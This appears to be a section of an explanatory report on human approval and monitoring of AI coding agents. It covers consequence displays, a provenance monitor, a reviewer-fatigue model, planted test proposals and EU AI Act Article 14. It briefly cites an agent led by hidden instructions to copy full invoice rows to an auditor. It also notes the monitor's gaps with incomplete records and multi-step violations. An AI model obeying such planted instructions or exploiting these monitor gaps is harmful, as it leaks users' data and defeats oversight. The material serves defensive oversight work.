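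The agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find. Wang and colleagues point out that new goals emerge during a task, so a user can't specify every permission in advance. In the invoice example, the user would have approved a plan to send the auditor a summary, but the hidden instructions that led the agent to copy the full invoice rows came later.

Approving a plan could reasonably cover reversible edits inside the project. The user would be asked again before any data leaves or when the agent departs from the plan. However, software would have to decide what counts as a departure, and auto mode's classifier makes most of its mistakes on a very similar decision, about whether what the user said earlier covers the current action.

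The user can also review the work after the agent finishes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several approval systems for coding agents, including YoloFS, which blocks nothing. After every command, the agent receives a summary of the changes and can reverse them, and the user receives the staged result at the end. A developer might then review three changed files instead of forty commands. This works for files that stay on the machine, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

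### Showing the consequence of an action

Zhong and colleagues noted that prompts often show a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most effective display stated this consequence. It also quoted the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and let the user open the recorded events behind the statement.

Compared with an ordinary prompt, this display more than halved approval of unsafe requests and raised people's accuracy on questions about what was happening from 57.1 to 81.7 per cent. People also found the task more demanding, with an average workload score of 43.0, up from 27.3 with the ordinary prompt.

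Its estimated advantage over a full log of the same facts was 7.9 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain. It had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

To write the statement, the system has to know where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that records the sources of everything the agent creates. If the agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorded ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

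L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The file report.csv therefore keeps its link to the raw invoices even if the agent copies it under another name. The rule is cautious, because a file inherits sensitive ancestors even from an input that contributed nothing to its contents. ADEPT-50's labelling rule was similarly cautious, so it overclassified harmless files.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned an undecided result for 6. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions, the number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

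These results depend on complete records, which real tools may not provide. When part of the records was missing, the monitor caught only 64 per cent of the violations that built up over several steps. A confident but false statement might also mislead the user more than an uninformative prompt would, but Hossain and colleagues did not test this.

They suggest sending the user only the cases that the monitor can't decide. With complete records, only eight of the 240 test cases were undecided, and six of those were violations. The share of violations would be lower in ordinary use, because half the test cases were violations, but the user would still face far fewer questions, and each would be more likely to matter.

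### Treating attention as a budget

An organisation that keeps some human approvals has to decide how many to ask for. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each question uses up. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the number she can handle before tiring, s is the loss of reliability with each further request, and r_min is the lowest level it can reach. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 80 per cent at the 35th and only 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

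Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send to the reviewer so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

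| Requests before fatigue starts (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, asking about everything is worse because each unnecessary question makes the reviewer less reliable on all later ones. Suppose her reliability has fallen to 0.8, and 20 more requests are coming, each with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. If one extra question lowers her reliability by 0.02 on each of the 20, she can expect to miss another 0.02 × 20 × 0.3 = 0.12 dangerous actions. The extra question is worth asking only if it would catch more than that, so the action must have more than a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, since 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12.

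Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The labels are also one person's judgement. When a language model labelled the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Clearer questions or an automatic check would help such reviewers more than fewer prompts would.

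### Evidence that approvals are real

An organisation may tell customers or regulators that a person approves everything important its agent does. Hsu and colleagues propose testing that claim against the approval log. They distinguish agents that need a person's approval for every material action from more independent agents that ask for help only when they need it. If the log shows that people approve requests by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as more independent, regardless of its settings.

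The evidence they suggest includes how long people take to decide, how often people edit or refuse a proposal, and whether the prompt names the resource the action would affect. They also suggest planting incorrect proposals, which the system intercepts if someone approves them.

Decision times are most useful when compared with the difficulty of the request. A reviewer can read "npm test" in two seconds, but not a twenty-line script. Edits are stronger evidence that someone read the request, because a person who corrects the amount in a payment must have looked at it. A low refusal rate proves little if the agent is usually right. Reviewers can also easily fake all three measures once managers set targets for them, for example by waiting before clicking or changing a comma.

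Planted proposals are harder to fake, and they are easier to use with agents than with a guard. The organisation can change the text of a prompt without changing the command behind it, as Anthropic did in its experiment, so a wrong approval does no harm. Hsu and colleagues published their scheme as a working draft and set no pass mark for any of these measures.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The rule could therefore cover an agent that rejects applicants, but it would not normally cover one that only helps a developer write code.

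The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must also match the system's risks and autonomy. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as from camera footage, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

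Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an organisation could combine automatic checks with human review of the most serious decisions. It also sets no minimum detection rate. An organisation could give staff a working stop button and a warning about automation bias, and they could still approve every request unread. A regulator could argue that this oversight was ineffective, but would need evidence, such as the results of planted tests, to prove it.

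An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
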